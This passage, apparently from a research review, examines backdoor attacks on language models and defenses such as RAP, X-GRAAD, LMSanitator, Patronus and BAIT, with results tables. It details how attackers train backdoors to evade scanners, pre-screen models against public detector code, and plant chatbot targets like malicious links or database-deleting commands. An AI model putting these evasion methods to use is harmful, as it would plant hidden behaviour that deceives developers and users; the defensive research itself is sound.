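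*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defense that makes a single, carefully prepared change to the text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* describes this change as adding a word, constructed by the defender, that greatly lowers the probability of the predicted label in clean text but has little effect when a trigger is present. If the probability hardly falls, RAP treats the text as triggered. Both STRIP and RAP reject suspicious texts, so a legitimate text that they flag gets no label.

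RAP performed badly in the tests by Kim and colleagues, even though they allowed it to reject 5% of clean texts. ASR was at least 88% for POR and NeuBA in all 18 combinations of attack, task and training method, and ranged from 18% to 98% for BadPre.

This is somewhat surprising, since a trigger that fixes the output vector should also keep the prediction steady. Kim and colleagues explain that a task-agnostic attacker doesn't train the model toward a target label, so clean and triggered texts end up with similar probabilities. For example, the toy sentiment classifier gave the attack vector a probability of 0.82 for "negative", which would be normal for a bad review. RAP works only if clean texts react much more strongly than triggered ones. STRIP relies on a similar contrast and might fail for the same reason, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested it.

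### Looking for a word that dominates the model

X-GRAAD, from Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, looks for a single token with an unusually strong influence on the model. It gives each token two scores:

- **Attention.** The total attention the token receives from all the tokens in the text, averaged over every attention operation in every layer, minus the average for the text's tokens.
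- **Gradient.** How strongly the predicted label's score would respond to a small change in the token's embedding, divided by the average for the text's tokens.

X-GRAAD multiplies the two scores and uses the highest product as the text's anomaly score. If that score is above a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token, so that "cf" might become "cxf", and runs the model again. The sentence stays mostly intact, but the trigger no longer matches.

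Das and colleagues usually set the threshold so that 95% of clean texts score below it, so the filter alters a word in about one clean text in 20. For ALBERT, whose scores are less spread out, they use 65%, and the filter alters about one clean text in three. The damage is limited because the change is small and often leaves the label the same. Kim and colleagues had tried deleting tokens that received a lot of attention, and found that this often lowered accuracy considerably.

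X-GRAAD doesn't depend on a fixed attack vector, so it can also be useful against BadPre, which has none. Das and colleagues tested it on a BERT model with a BadPre backdoor, fine-tuned on the film reviews in SST-2. ASR was 0.3% with X-GRAAD, compared with 20.8% with ONION and 92.9% with RAP. Accuracy on clean text was 92.2% with X-GRAAD and 93.0% with the other two. The result is promising, but it covers one task-agnostic attack on one model and one dataset.

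The rest of their experiments used backdoors aimed at a single task. On BERT, X-GRAAD also worked against multi-word triggers. With the trigger "a crimson echo", for instance, most of the anomaly score fell on "crimson", and altering the suspicious token reduced ASR from 100% to 5.8%. Results were less consistent on other models. In the worst case, a DeBERTa model trained on AG News, ASR was 48.5% with X-GRAAD but 3.9% with ONION. X-GRAAD relies on one token standing out in both attention and gradient, and in some models the trigger evidently doesn't stand out enough.

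## The assumptions behind vector inversion and what happens when they fail

LMSanitator never learns the trigger, so it depends entirely on what a trigger does to the model's output. The reasoning behind it has five premises:

1. A trigger moves the output vector far from where it would normally be.
2. Different texts with the same trigger have nearly the same output vector.
3. A search that starts from ordinary words can reach that vector.
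4. The vector stays the same when a developer adapts the model to a task.
5. One output vector decides the result, so the defender knows where to look.

Scanning a downloaded model doesn't require the vector to survive adaptation, because the scan happens before adaptation. Filtering the inputs of a finished system requires all five premises to hold. Wei and colleagues tested attacks designed to break the first three. The main objection from later work concerns the fourth.

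### Outputs that stay close to normal ones

In an ordinary task-agnostic backdoor, the first two premises hold by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues checked them on BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. In a clean model, a text's output vectors with and without a trigger word had a similarity of 0.97. In a backdoored model, the similarity was 0.08. Also in the backdoored model, two different clean texts had a similarity of 0.69, while two different texts with the trigger had a similarity of 0.99.

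An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can train the model to hide these signs. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the attack so that it also kept triggered outputs close to clean ones. They built 30 RoBERTa-base models for each of several strengths of this constraint, scanned them, and measured the attack on AG News. The table shows the results for POR, from the weakest constraint to the strongest. The second column shows how often inserting a trigger in a text produced the label the classifier gives the trigger alone. This rate matters to an attacker who wants a particular label.

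| ASR | Trigger produces its own label | Accuracy on clean text | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 98% | 91% | 91.8% | 97% |
| 83% | 54% | 91.5% | 87% |
| 40% | 28% | 91.8% | 60% |
| 27% | 11% | 91.1% | 40% |
| 9% | 5% | 91.9% | 0% |

Concealing the backdoor weakens the attack. By the time 40% of the models escape detection, the triggers fail on most texts. Accuracy on clean text barely changes, so a developer who tests only accuracy would notice nothing.

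BToP was harder to hide than the other attack, but hiding it reduced ASR less. Its ASR stayed at 100% while detection fell to between 90% and 93%. Under the strongest constraint, ASR was 84% and detection was 77%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the two attacks respond differently because they use different measures of distance to the attack vector.

This test gives the attacker two conflicting goals, since the attack still targets a vector unlike normal outputs while the constraint favors similarity to them. An attacker could avoid the conflict by choosing an attack vector that already resembles a normal output. Wei and colleagues considered something similar when they estimated the filter's false alarms, but they report no scan of a model built that way. The scan might still work, because its distance threshold is loose and two unrelated sentences can have quite different output vectors.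 The filter would probably be affected more than the scan, because clean texts would match the attack vector more often.

Their other test of this premise changed the trigger instead of the outputs. LMSanitator measures how far an output is from the output for a clean sentence. If the trigger is a common word, some of those "clean" sentences already contain it, and adding it again wouldn't change their outputs much. Wei and colleagues therefore made POR triggers from rare, moderately common and frequent words, based on how often the words appeared in the defender's own sentences.

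| Model | Rare | Moderate | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using common words as triggers didn't help the attacker, and a rough calculation suggests why. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the text, a 25-word sentence has about a 2.5% chance of containing it. A batch of 32 sentences would then contain it less than once on average, so nearly all the reference outputs would still be normal. Wei and colleagues also had to combine the common words into phrases, because the attack didn't converge when they used the words individually, and a phrase is rarer than the words in it.

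Surprisingly, rare words, which attackers usually choose, were the hardest to detect on RoBERTa-large. Wei and colleagues suggest that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so the search has to go further to reach them.

### Outputs that don't gather at one point

The second premise turned out to be easier to break. Wei and colleagues again modified the attack on RoBERTa-base, this time to spread out the outputs for different texts with the same trigger. These are the results for POR on AG News:

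| ASR | Trigger produces its own label | Accuracy on clean text | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| 78% | 38% | 89% | 50% |
| 41% | 18% | 88% | 3% |
| 21% | 10% | 85% | 0% |

When ASR fell to 78%, LMSanitator caught only half of the models. In the earlier test, where the attacker kept the outputs close to normal, it caught 87% of the models at a slightly higher ASR of 83%. At an ASR of about 40%, it caught 60% of the models with outputs close to normal but only one in 30 of those with scattered outputs. This difference would be expected because the agreement threshold is strict, allowing each entry of the vector to vary by only about 0.2.

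Scattering has two disadvantages for the attacker. First, it reduces accuracy on clean text, by three points when the ASR is 78% and by seven at the highest level of scattering. A developer could notice this by comparing the model with an ordinary RoBERTa, if a suitable one exists. Second, the attacker loses control over which wrong label appears. At the same 78% ASR, a trigger produces its own label only 38% of the time. This matters when classifying news topics, but not in a two-label task such as spam detection, where any error on a spam email is the one the spammer wants.

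BToP followed the same pattern. LMSanitator detected 63% of the models at an ASR of 86%, and none at an ASR of 32%. Accuracy on clean text fell from 88% at the weakest scattering to 85% at the 32% ASR.

Multiplying the share of models that escape detection by the ASR gives an estimate of how much of the attack gets past the scan. With the weakest scattering, nothing does. With moderate scattering, half of the models escape and the triggers work on 78% of texts, so the product is 39%. With heavy scattering, 97% escape and the triggers work on 41%, so it is 40%. Moderate and heavy scattering are therefore about equally good for an attacker who wants errors of any kind. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that triggers work as well in the models that escape as in those that don't. LMSanitator probably misses the models with the most scattered outputs, and their triggers may also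 be the weakest. Wei and colleagues don't report ASR separately for the missed models.

LMSanitator's code is public, so an attacker can also scan each model before uploading it and discard the ones that fail. If half pass, this takes two attempts on average. The defender can respond by running more searches than the attacker did, but will get more false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues found that modifying a backdoor to evade inversion weakens it more when the developer fine-tunes the model. They modified NeuBA and POR on BERT-base in much the same two ways, either keeping triggered outputs close to clean ones or scattering them, then fine-tuned the models on four tasks. ASR was low in every case, even without a defence. Fine-tuning seems to remove much of what remains of a backdoor that the attacker has already weakened. A frozen model lacks this added protection.

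### Attacks that never chose a vector

UOR and BadPre have no vector that the attacker fixed in advance, so testing LMSanitator on them would show how much it depends on one. Wei and colleagues did not test it on either attack. Kim and colleagues tested both attacks against several defences, but not against LMSanitator. Zhao and colleagues describe UOR and compare their method with a modified LMSanitator, but only on NeuBA and POR. None of these papers shows how LMSanitator performs on an attack without a fixed vector.

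There are reasons to expect LMSanitator's scan to work on UOR. The scan searches for abnormal outputs that agree with one another, whether a person or a training process chose the point where they gather. UOR's training pulls together the outputs of texts that share a trigger, but it is an open question whether it pulls them close enough to pass the agreement threshold.

The filter could have more trouble with learned vectors. It requires 80% of the signs to match across triggered texts. The hand-chosen vectors in POR consist of 1s and −1s, so every entry is far from zero and a small disturbance won't change its sign. A learned vector may have many entries near zero, and their signs could differ from one triggered text to the next.

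BadPre looks like a harder case because its training only rewards wrong predictions, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that its triggered outputs may cluster anyway. With adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning (three ways of training a few added weights while the model stays frozen), ASR on RoBERTa was about 51% for film reviews and 77% for AG News. These rates are close to what we would see if every trigger sent every text to the same label, which would misclassify about half of the film reviews and three-quarters of the news stories. The strongest trigger also sent at least 98% of the texts from other labels to a single label. So BadPre's outputs at least fall in the same region of the classifier, though they might still be too spread out for LMSanitator, since many different vectors can lead to the same label.

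### A point that the search doesn't reach

The search can miss even a perfect attack vector. An attacker can make detection less likely by planting fewer vectors, which gives the search fewer to find. Wei and colleagues planted a single POR vector in 30 models of each type, with either a word or a phrase as the trigger. On RoBERTa-large, LMSanitator detected 77% of the models with word triggers and 80% of those with phrases. It detected 97% of the RoBERTa-base models and all the BERT models. With two vectors, detection on RoBERTa-large rose to 83% for words and 93% for phrases.

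Phrases may be easier to find because part of a long trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. This gives the search several partial solutions.

More runs would probably catch some of the missed models, but they would also flag more clean ones. The extra runs would help less if the missed models are harder to search.

An attacker who plants only one vector has little chance of making the model predict a particular label. Using one vector reduces the attack's success much less when the goal is to cause any error, so a single-vector backdoor in a large model is a reasonable choice for that goal.

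All of these tests used triggers that the attacker inserts as words. A trigger can also be a writing style, such as that of the Bible, which changes the whole sentence. Zhao and colleagues found that texts rewritten in this style had tightly clustered outputs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for clean texts. LMSanitator searches by inserting seven embeddings at one place in the sentence. These embeddings would only need to produce the same output, not imitate the style, but it's not obvious that they could do so without changing the rest of the sentence. Wei and colleagues didn't test style triggers.

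### A vector that moves during fine-tuning

The filter compares the adapted model's output with vectors recovered from the original model. This works only if adaptation leaves those vectors roughly unchanged.

Wei and colleagues planted a POR backdoor in RoBERTa-base, then adapted the model to AG News by fine-tuning and by prompt-tuning, using training sets of different sizes. With fine-tuning, ASR gradually fell as the training set grew, but with prompt-tuning it stayed high. They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. Prompt-tuning can't overwrite the backdoor because it doesn't change the weights that hold it.

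In a plot of the triggered outputs after training on 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned outputs lay close to the attack vector and the fine-tuned ones lay far from it. The plot used t-SNE, which draws vectors with hundreds of entries on a flat page. t-SNE is good at showing which points are neighbours but can distort longer distances, so the plot can't show how many signs would still have matched.

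But fine-tuning doesn't always remove the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT and fine-tuned all its weights for three passes through each training set, with no defence. The table shows ASR in percent. The two POR columns cover the stepwise and block schemes from the first section. The clean model's figures show how often ordinary errors count as successful attacks.

| Task | Training texts | Clean model | NeuBA | POR, stepwise | POR, block |
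|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam (spam) | 2,603 | 4.1 | 40.9 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 8,544 | 25.3 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 11,916 | 30.9 | 87.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 22,500 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Enron (spam) | 24,944 | 0.4 | 31.5 | 58.6 | 35.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 60,614 | 8.0 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
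| Twitter (abusive tweets) | 69,632 | 7.4 | 26.9 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 108,000 | 5.6 | 34.8 | 78.0 | 91.4 |
| Yelp (restaurant ratings) | 585,000 | 12.1 | 23.8 | 80.1 | 95.4 |

A developer can't count on fine-tuning to make a suspicious model safe, since POR still worked on at least 80% of Yelp reviews after the model was fine-tuned on 585,000 of them. NeuBA was much weaker and nearly disappeared on IMDB. Training set size was a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survived here, since POR did worse on Enron than on datasets more than 20 times as large. The AG News results seem to disagree with Wei and colleagues' finding that POR fades, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Wei and colleagues used RoBERTa, while Zhao and colleagues used BERT and inserted each trigger three times per text when they planted the backdoor.

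Zhao and colleagues base their main objection to LMSanitator on this persistence. They call it the "parameter shift" problem. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which moves the output for triggered texts. The defender's list of vectors is then out of date, but the same trigger word still works.

The toy sentiment classifier shows how this could happen. Its weights were (0.5, −1, 1, 0), and the defender recovered an attack vector with the signs (+, +, −, −). Suppose fine-tuning moves the triggered output to (−0.2, 0.9, −0.8, 0.3) and, for simplicity, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The weighted sum is now −1.8, so the trigger still turns a positive review into a negative one. But only two of the four signs match the recovered vector, which is below the required 80%, so the filter doesn't flag the input.

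The objection is logically sound, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how far the attack vectors moved during fine-tuning or how many signs still matched. Their comparison with LMSanitator doesn't settle the matter either, because they rebuilt LMSanitator to search for trigger words. The best evidence that the vectors move comes from Wei and colleagues' own plot and a similar one by Kim and colleagues. In the latter, full fine-tuning changed the outputs of a POR-backdoored RoBERTa so much that it predicted the correct label again, so the attack failed. The dangerous case is one where the vector moves but the attack still works. Zhao and colleagues' high ASR figures make this plausible but don't show it directly.

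Wei and colleagues designed the filter for prompt-tuning, where the weights stay frozen, and they don't claim that it works after fine-tuning. The objection therefore identifies a limit of the filter but doesn't affect the scan. A developer who plans to fine-tune can still scan the model first and reject it if LMSanitator finds an attack vector, regardless of how fine-tuning would change that vector.

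A developer who wants to fine-tune a flagged model anyway has a harder problem. The developer could update the vectors by inserting the soft prompts that LMSanitator saved for them into the fine-tuned model and recording the new outputs. This would work if the prompt and the real trigger affect the model in the same way and their outputs shift together during fine-tuning, which needs to be tested. The developer could also run the whole search again on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models that Wei and colleagues scanned in their detection test were all clean, and they report no results for backdoored models after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also brings the outputs of texts with the same label closer together, which could make a triggered output look less unusual.

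### Frozen models with added layers

Adapters and LoRA fall between prompt-tuning and fine-tuning. In both, the developer freezes the pretrained weights and trains extra weights that change what the model computes.

An adapter is a small trainable layer between the model's existing layers. LoRA instead adds a correction, BA, to some of the existing weight tables, so that a frozen table W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thinner tables. In RoBERTa-base, W may have 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Kim and colleagues used thin tables with a width of 16, which together have 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 entries. They applied LoRA to two tables in each of the 12 layers, so the number of weights they trained was 0.47% of the number in the full model, compared with 1.44% for their adapters.

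These small additions did little to stop the backdoors. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa, then fine-tuned it for three tasks with adapters, LoRA or prefix-tuning. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers worked. With no defence, POR had an ASR of 100% in all nine combinations of task and method, and NeuBA had at least 98%. They also found that the outputs of an adapter model for film reviews were very similar to the attack vectors, particularly in the upper layers.

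Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that LMSanitator is not applicable to these methods. They didn't test this claim, and it seems too strong. The scan doesn't depend on how the developer will adapt the model. The filter only needs to read an output vector just before the classifier, which is as easy in a model with adapters as in a prompt-tuned one. Wei and colleagues also tested the filter on P-tuning v2, which is very close to prefix-tuning because both put trainable numbers at every attention layer.

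Kim and colleagues' similarity scores don't measure how many signs still match. That number can vary, since their own defence, Obliviate, pushes outputs away from attack vectors by training only the added layers. Freezing the original weights keeps the backdoor in the model but doesn't stop the output from changing.

Wei and colleagues' results on prompt-tuned models show some of the same variation. Without the filter, ASR was above 99% in 20 of the 24 combinations that used P-tuning, but in only 19 of the 48 that used P-tuning v2. They don't explain the difference, which may not come from the tuning methods, because they used different attacks with each. On BERT-large, POR had an ASR of 100% on a set of yes/no questions and only 19% on Yelp ratings. A developer who uses adapters or LoRA could check the filter in advance by feeding the saved soft prompts into the adapted model and counting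 how many signs still match.

### Backdoors with no single vector to watch

The last premise holds when a classifier bases its decision on one output vector. Some backdoors don't work through such a vector.

Task-specific backdoors, the most familiar kind, force a label instead of a vector, so the output vector can be anything that leads to that label. In the toy sentiment classifier, (1, 0, 1, 0) gives a sum of 1.5 and (0.2, −1.5, 0, 0.8) gives 1.6, so both are classified as "positive" although the vectors are quite different. The vectors of triggered reviews could end up among those of genuine positive reviews, without standing out or gathering at one point. Some task-specific backdoors may happen to produce outputs that LMSanitator can find, but the attack works without them.

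These backdoors can also survive in frozen models. Kim and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by words, sentence structures and writing styles on a film-review task. ASR was between 94% and 100% with adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning. So a model that passes LMSanitator's scan may still have a backdoor for the developer's task, if the attacker guessed that task. PICCOLO and DBS are better suited to that threat, since they search for a trigger that forces a label.

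An attacker can also put the backdoor in the soft prompt and leave the pretrained model clean. Wei and colleagues mention two such attacks, PPT and BadPrompt. Scanning the model would find nothing because the backdoor isn't in it. Wei and colleagues argue that this threat is less realistic, as soft prompts don't take much compute to train and developers have little reason to download one from a stranger.

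Generated text poses a different problem because the attacker needs a sequence of vectors instead of a single one. A model writes text one token at a time, and the output vector at each position determines the next token. If a trigger makes a model write "The product is safe", the vector that leads to "product" has to differ from the one that leads to "safe". Forcing every position to the same attack vector would make the model repeat one word. The sequence may also change with the user's question. LMSanitator's search therefore has no single target, and its filter has no fixed list to compare with.

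The limit comes from how a developer uses the model, not from its size or design. Zhao and colleagues planted NeuBA and POR backdoors in GPT-Neo, a text generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and used it as a classifier. Without a defence, ASR was at least 93% on three tasks and between 40% and 51% on Enron spam. A fixed attack vector can therefore control a text generator when a classifier receives its output. They also planted POR in an embedding model, which turns a text into one vector, and ASR on film reviews was above 99%. Such models give LMSanitator an obvious vector to examine, but neither experiment tested a backdoor in generated text.

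## Searching for trigger words or target text instead

Fine-tuning can move an attack vector, but the trigger word stays the same, so a defender who knows the word can block it however the developer later adapts the model. Zhao and colleagues built Patronus on this reasoning. Like PICCOLO, Patronus searches for real words, but it evaluates them by their effect on the pretrained model's output vector, so it doesn't need a classifier.

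### Three signs of a trigger

LMSanitator looks for an input that moves the output vector far from its normal position and gives different texts the same output vector. Patronus uses both signs and also checks that texts with different triggers have clearly different output vectors. It expects this difference because attackers usually plant several vectors spread far apart. Checking for it requires comparing candidates with one another, so Patronus looks for eight words at once by default.

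Zhao and colleagues first combine the signs in a ratio:

L = D_IC / (D_DS × D_IR)

D_DS compares texts with and without a candidate word, D_IC compares different texts that contain the same candidate, and D_IR compares texts that contain different candidates. All three use a function called dis, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a distance, but their inequalities only make sense if dis is a similarity. For instance, they write that dis between a clean text and its triggered copy is much smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one, but the distance is much larger. If dis is a similarity, their measurements on BERT give D_IC / D_DS = 0.99 / 0.08, or about 12, in a backdoored model and 0.65 / 0.97, or about 0.7, in a clean one. A search for triggers would then have to raise the loss L, although a search normally lowers its loss.

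The search itself minimises a different formula, a contrastive loss, which doesn't have this problem. Let z_i be the output vector of text i, scaled to length 1, so that z_i·z_j is the cosine similarity of two texts. Texts with the same candidate word form a group, and clean texts form a group of their own. If P(i) is the set of other texts in i's group, the loss is

L = Σ_i −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} ln [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

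The fraction in square brackets is a softmax share with temperature τ = 0.5. It is large when text i is much more similar to a member of its own group than to everything else.

This example uses two sentences, each with and without one candidate word. Text i is the first sentence with the word. The similarities are invented but close to those Zhao and colleagues measured.

| | Real trigger | Harmless word |
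|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the second sentence with the word | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to the first sentence without the word | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Similarity to the second sentence without the word | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Share that goes to its own group | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.28 | 1.29 |

A harmless word leaves the sentence closest to its own clean version, so the share is small and the loss is high. The loss also rises if two of the eight candidates lead to the same attack vector, because their groups then overlap. This penalty has the same purpose as LMSanitator's path loss, but doesn't need a list of vectors already found.

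Patronus uses the same kind of loss that UOR uses to plant its backdoors, but it changes the words instead of the model's weights.

### Swapping one word for another

A search over real words can't move in small steps, so Patronus estimates what a whole swap would do. If e_t is the embedding of the current word, e_w is the embedding of a possible replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss at e_t, then

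change in loss ≈ (e_w − e_t)·g.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (0.2, 0.5), and g is (3, −1). Moving to a word at (−0.1, 0.6) should change the loss by 3 × (−0.3) − 1 × 0.1 = −1.0. Moving to a word at (0.3, 0.9) should change it by only −0.1, so the first word is the better choice. A single gradient gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, whereas testing each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would mean running the model on that many altered batches.

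The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new word. That is doubtful when words are far apart and the loss surface is rugged. Patronus has two ways of using the estimate:

- **Greedy search** replaces each of the eight words with the one that has the best estimate, without checking the real loss.
- **Beam search** shortlists five replacements for the first word, calculates the real loss for each, and keeps the three best sets of eight words. It then does the same for the second word, starting from all three sets, and so on. One update takes up to 110 loss calculations.

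Each round starts from random words and makes three updates. Patronus then takes the triggers it has identified out of the vocabulary and starts another round. In a test on ten models, one round found 46% to 71% of the planted triggers, depending on the attack, and five rounds found 83% to 92%.

The search can look for single tokens or whole words. In token mode, it can pick any token in the model's vocabulary. In word mode, it picks from 7,000 words of up to six tokens each, a setup Zhao and colleagues took from PICCOLO.

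### Checking the candidates

Every search returns eight words, even on a clean model, so Patronus tests each word by inserting it into clean texts and measuring two average similarities. S₁ is the average similarity between a text with the word and the same text without it. S₂ is the average similarity between different texts that contain the word. The word counts as a trigger if S₁ is below 0.4 and S₂ is above 0.9.

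On a BERT model with a POR backdoor, the planted trigger "cy" had an S₁ of 0.003 and an S₂ of 0.9999. The search also returned "housemates", which fails both tests with an S₁ of 0.93 and an S₂ of 0.72. On a clean BERT model, none of the 16 candidates from the two modes had an S₁ below 0.88 or an S₂ above 0.74.

Real triggers differ so much from ordinary words that the exact thresholds hardly matter. Accuracy on a mixed set of triggers and normal words stayed above 97% when Zhao and colleagues moved the first threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.85 and 0.95. LMSanitator, by contrast, is sensitive to changes in the third decimal place of its agreement threshold. Patronus's check also gives better evidence than LMSanitator's, because the candidate is a word an attacker could type.

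### Recall for models and for triggers

Zhao and colleagues ran Patronus on 436 models of eight types, each backdoored with NeuBA or one of the two POR schemes. It found at least one trigger in every model except one DeBERTa model backdoored with NeuBA. The paper's headline figure of 98.3% is the recall for DeBERTa, and recall for the other seven types was 100%.

There is much less evidence on false alarms. Patronus flagged none of 15 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. A scanner with LMSanitator's false-alarm rate of 6% would have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the 15. The clean models also differed, since Zhao and colleagues used pretrained models as published and Wei and colleagues used fine-tuned ones, which may be easier to mistake for backdoored models.

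Finding every trigger is harder than finding one. The next table shows the share of planted triggers each method found with its longest search, and the total hours for each row's set of up to 30 models.

| Trigger type and attack | Patronus, beam | Patronus, greedy | Rebuilt LMSanitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, NeuBA | 100.0% (12 h) | 92.9% (2 h) | 90.5% (20 h) |
| Token, POR stepwise | 100.0% (31 h) | 89.5% (4 h) | 91.8% (104 h) |
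| Token, POR block | 98.9% (32 h) | 93.7% (4 h) | 92.5% (84 h) |
| Word, NeuBA | 86.3% (15 h) | 77.9% (3 h) | 75.8% (24 h) |
| Word, POR stepwise | 77.0% (31 h) | 58.6% (5 h) | 60.9% (60 h) |
| Word, POR block | 83.6% (32 h) | 64.9% (5 h) | 70.2% (49 h) |

Beam search finds nearly all the single-token triggers but misses 14% to 23% of the whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues explain that the backdoor is spread over all the tokens of a rare word, which makes the gradient less informative. (They give the average recall for words as 86%, but the three figures in their table average 82%.)

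Patronus had higher recall than the rebuilt LMSanitator in every row and took less than half the time overall. The greedy version was about as good as the rebuilt LMSanitator in about one-fifteenth of the time. These results support Patronus's way of searching over words, but they don't show that it beats the original LMSanitator. Zhao and colleagues replaced LMSanitator's search over embeddings with a search over words, which took away its main advantage. They also stopped at 100 rounds to save time, whereas Wei and colleagues use 1,000 runs to find all the vectors. Recall on the stepwise POR backdoors was still rising when they stopped, having gained about ten percentage points between 50 and 100 rounds.

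About half of the words that Patronus flags are not triggers the attacker planted. Only 41% of the flagged tokens were real triggers, compared with 83% of the flagged whole words. Like LMSanitator's mixtures, the extra words don't make the verdict on a model wrong, but Patronus's filter blocks any input that contains one. Extra words that pass the two-threshold check probably do disturb the model, so blocking them is sensible. However, some may be words that customers use, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much ordinary text the filter would block.

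### Triggers outside the vocabulary

The near-perfect recall depends on using the mode that matches the trigger type. When Zhao and colleagues searched for tokens in BERT models with whole-word triggers, or for whole words in models with token triggers, Patronus missed every POR backdoor but caught three of four NeuBA backdoors. A defender therefore has to run both modes, which takes longer and creates two opportunities for a false alarm on each clean model.

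Some triggers fall outside both, such as a word that splits into several tokens and isn't on the list of 7,000. An attacker can easily find or invent such a word, and "Kinnikuman", from the NeuBA model on Hugging Face, could well be one. Patronus might still catch the backdoor if a single piece of the word is enough to activate it, as seems to happen with NeuBA, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test triggers from outside the list. LMSanitator doesn't have this weakness because its soft prompt can imitate words that aren't on any list.

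Attackers can also train the backdoored model to evade the search. Zhao and colleagues tried a modified POR attack that made the outputs for different triggers more alike. It still worked well after fine-tuning, and Patronus found about 92% of its triggers. They also tried two other modified attacks, which fine-tuning weakened, but didn't run Patronus on them, so we don't know how well it would work against them for a developer who keeps the model frozen.

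### Backdoors that fix an answer

None of this helps with a chatbot whose backdoor makes it write a particular sentence. The attacker trains the chatbot on ordinary questions with a trigger added, all paired with the same answer, called the target. The target might be propaganda for a politician, a link to a malicious website, or a command that deletes a database. There is no attack vector to find, and a defender who wants to invert the trigger must also guess the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are up to 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possible seven-token targets.

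In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and target together. They backdoored a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and ran four search methods on it, including DBS. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. The loss jumped up and down during the search, particularly each time the search added a word to the target, because the trigger then had to produce that word as well as the earlier ones.

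Their own method, BAIT, searches for the target text instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. In the poisoned examples, the target's words always appear in the same sequence, so the model learns to predict each word from the earlier ones as well as from the trigger. If a defender starts an answer with the first word of the target, the model tends to complete the rest, even though the question contains no trigger.

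Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the training examples with a target that begins with "Click", and only one clean answer in 100,000 begins that way. Then 99.9% of the answers that begin with "Click" are poisoned. Because "Click" almost never begins an answer without the trigger during training, the model has little chance to learn any other continuation.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. If Q(t) is the average probability that the model gives to the target's token number t after the earlier ones, over all kinds of question, then

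Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ].

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples, m is the length of the answer in tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability the model assigns to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it assigns to the correct answers to clean questions. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. Any token with a probability above 0.5 is the most likely one, so a defender could rebuild the target by always taking the most likely next token.

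The last term of the formula accounts for clean answers that contain the target's words. It is tiny because the derivation divides it by the vocabulary size, which assumes that clean answers are no more likely to contain those words than any others. This assumption is reasonable for strange targets but not for ones that begin with common words, and measured values sometimes fall below the bound.

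### How BAIT rebuilds the target

BAIT needs about 20 clean questions and works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to every question.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the questions.
3. Calculate the entropy of these averages. If it is 1.0 or more, the answers are going in different directions, so give up on this starting token.
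4. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to all the answers.
5. If it is between 0.5 and 1.0, try each of the five most likely tokens, look one step further ahead, and add the one that leads to the most confident next step.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. Its score is the average probability of the tokens added.
7. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is above 0.9.

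Step 5 handles targets that begin with common words. In one test, the target began "We have kidnapped you". Averaged over 20 questions, the probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking one step ahead solved the problem, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. Shen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the error to the small number of questions. With 300 questions, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

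BAIT needs only the model's probabilities for each next token, not its weights or gradients. Shen, Cheng and colleagues could therefore test three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered the exact target from two and five of the target's seven tokens from the third.

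### BAIT's results and failures

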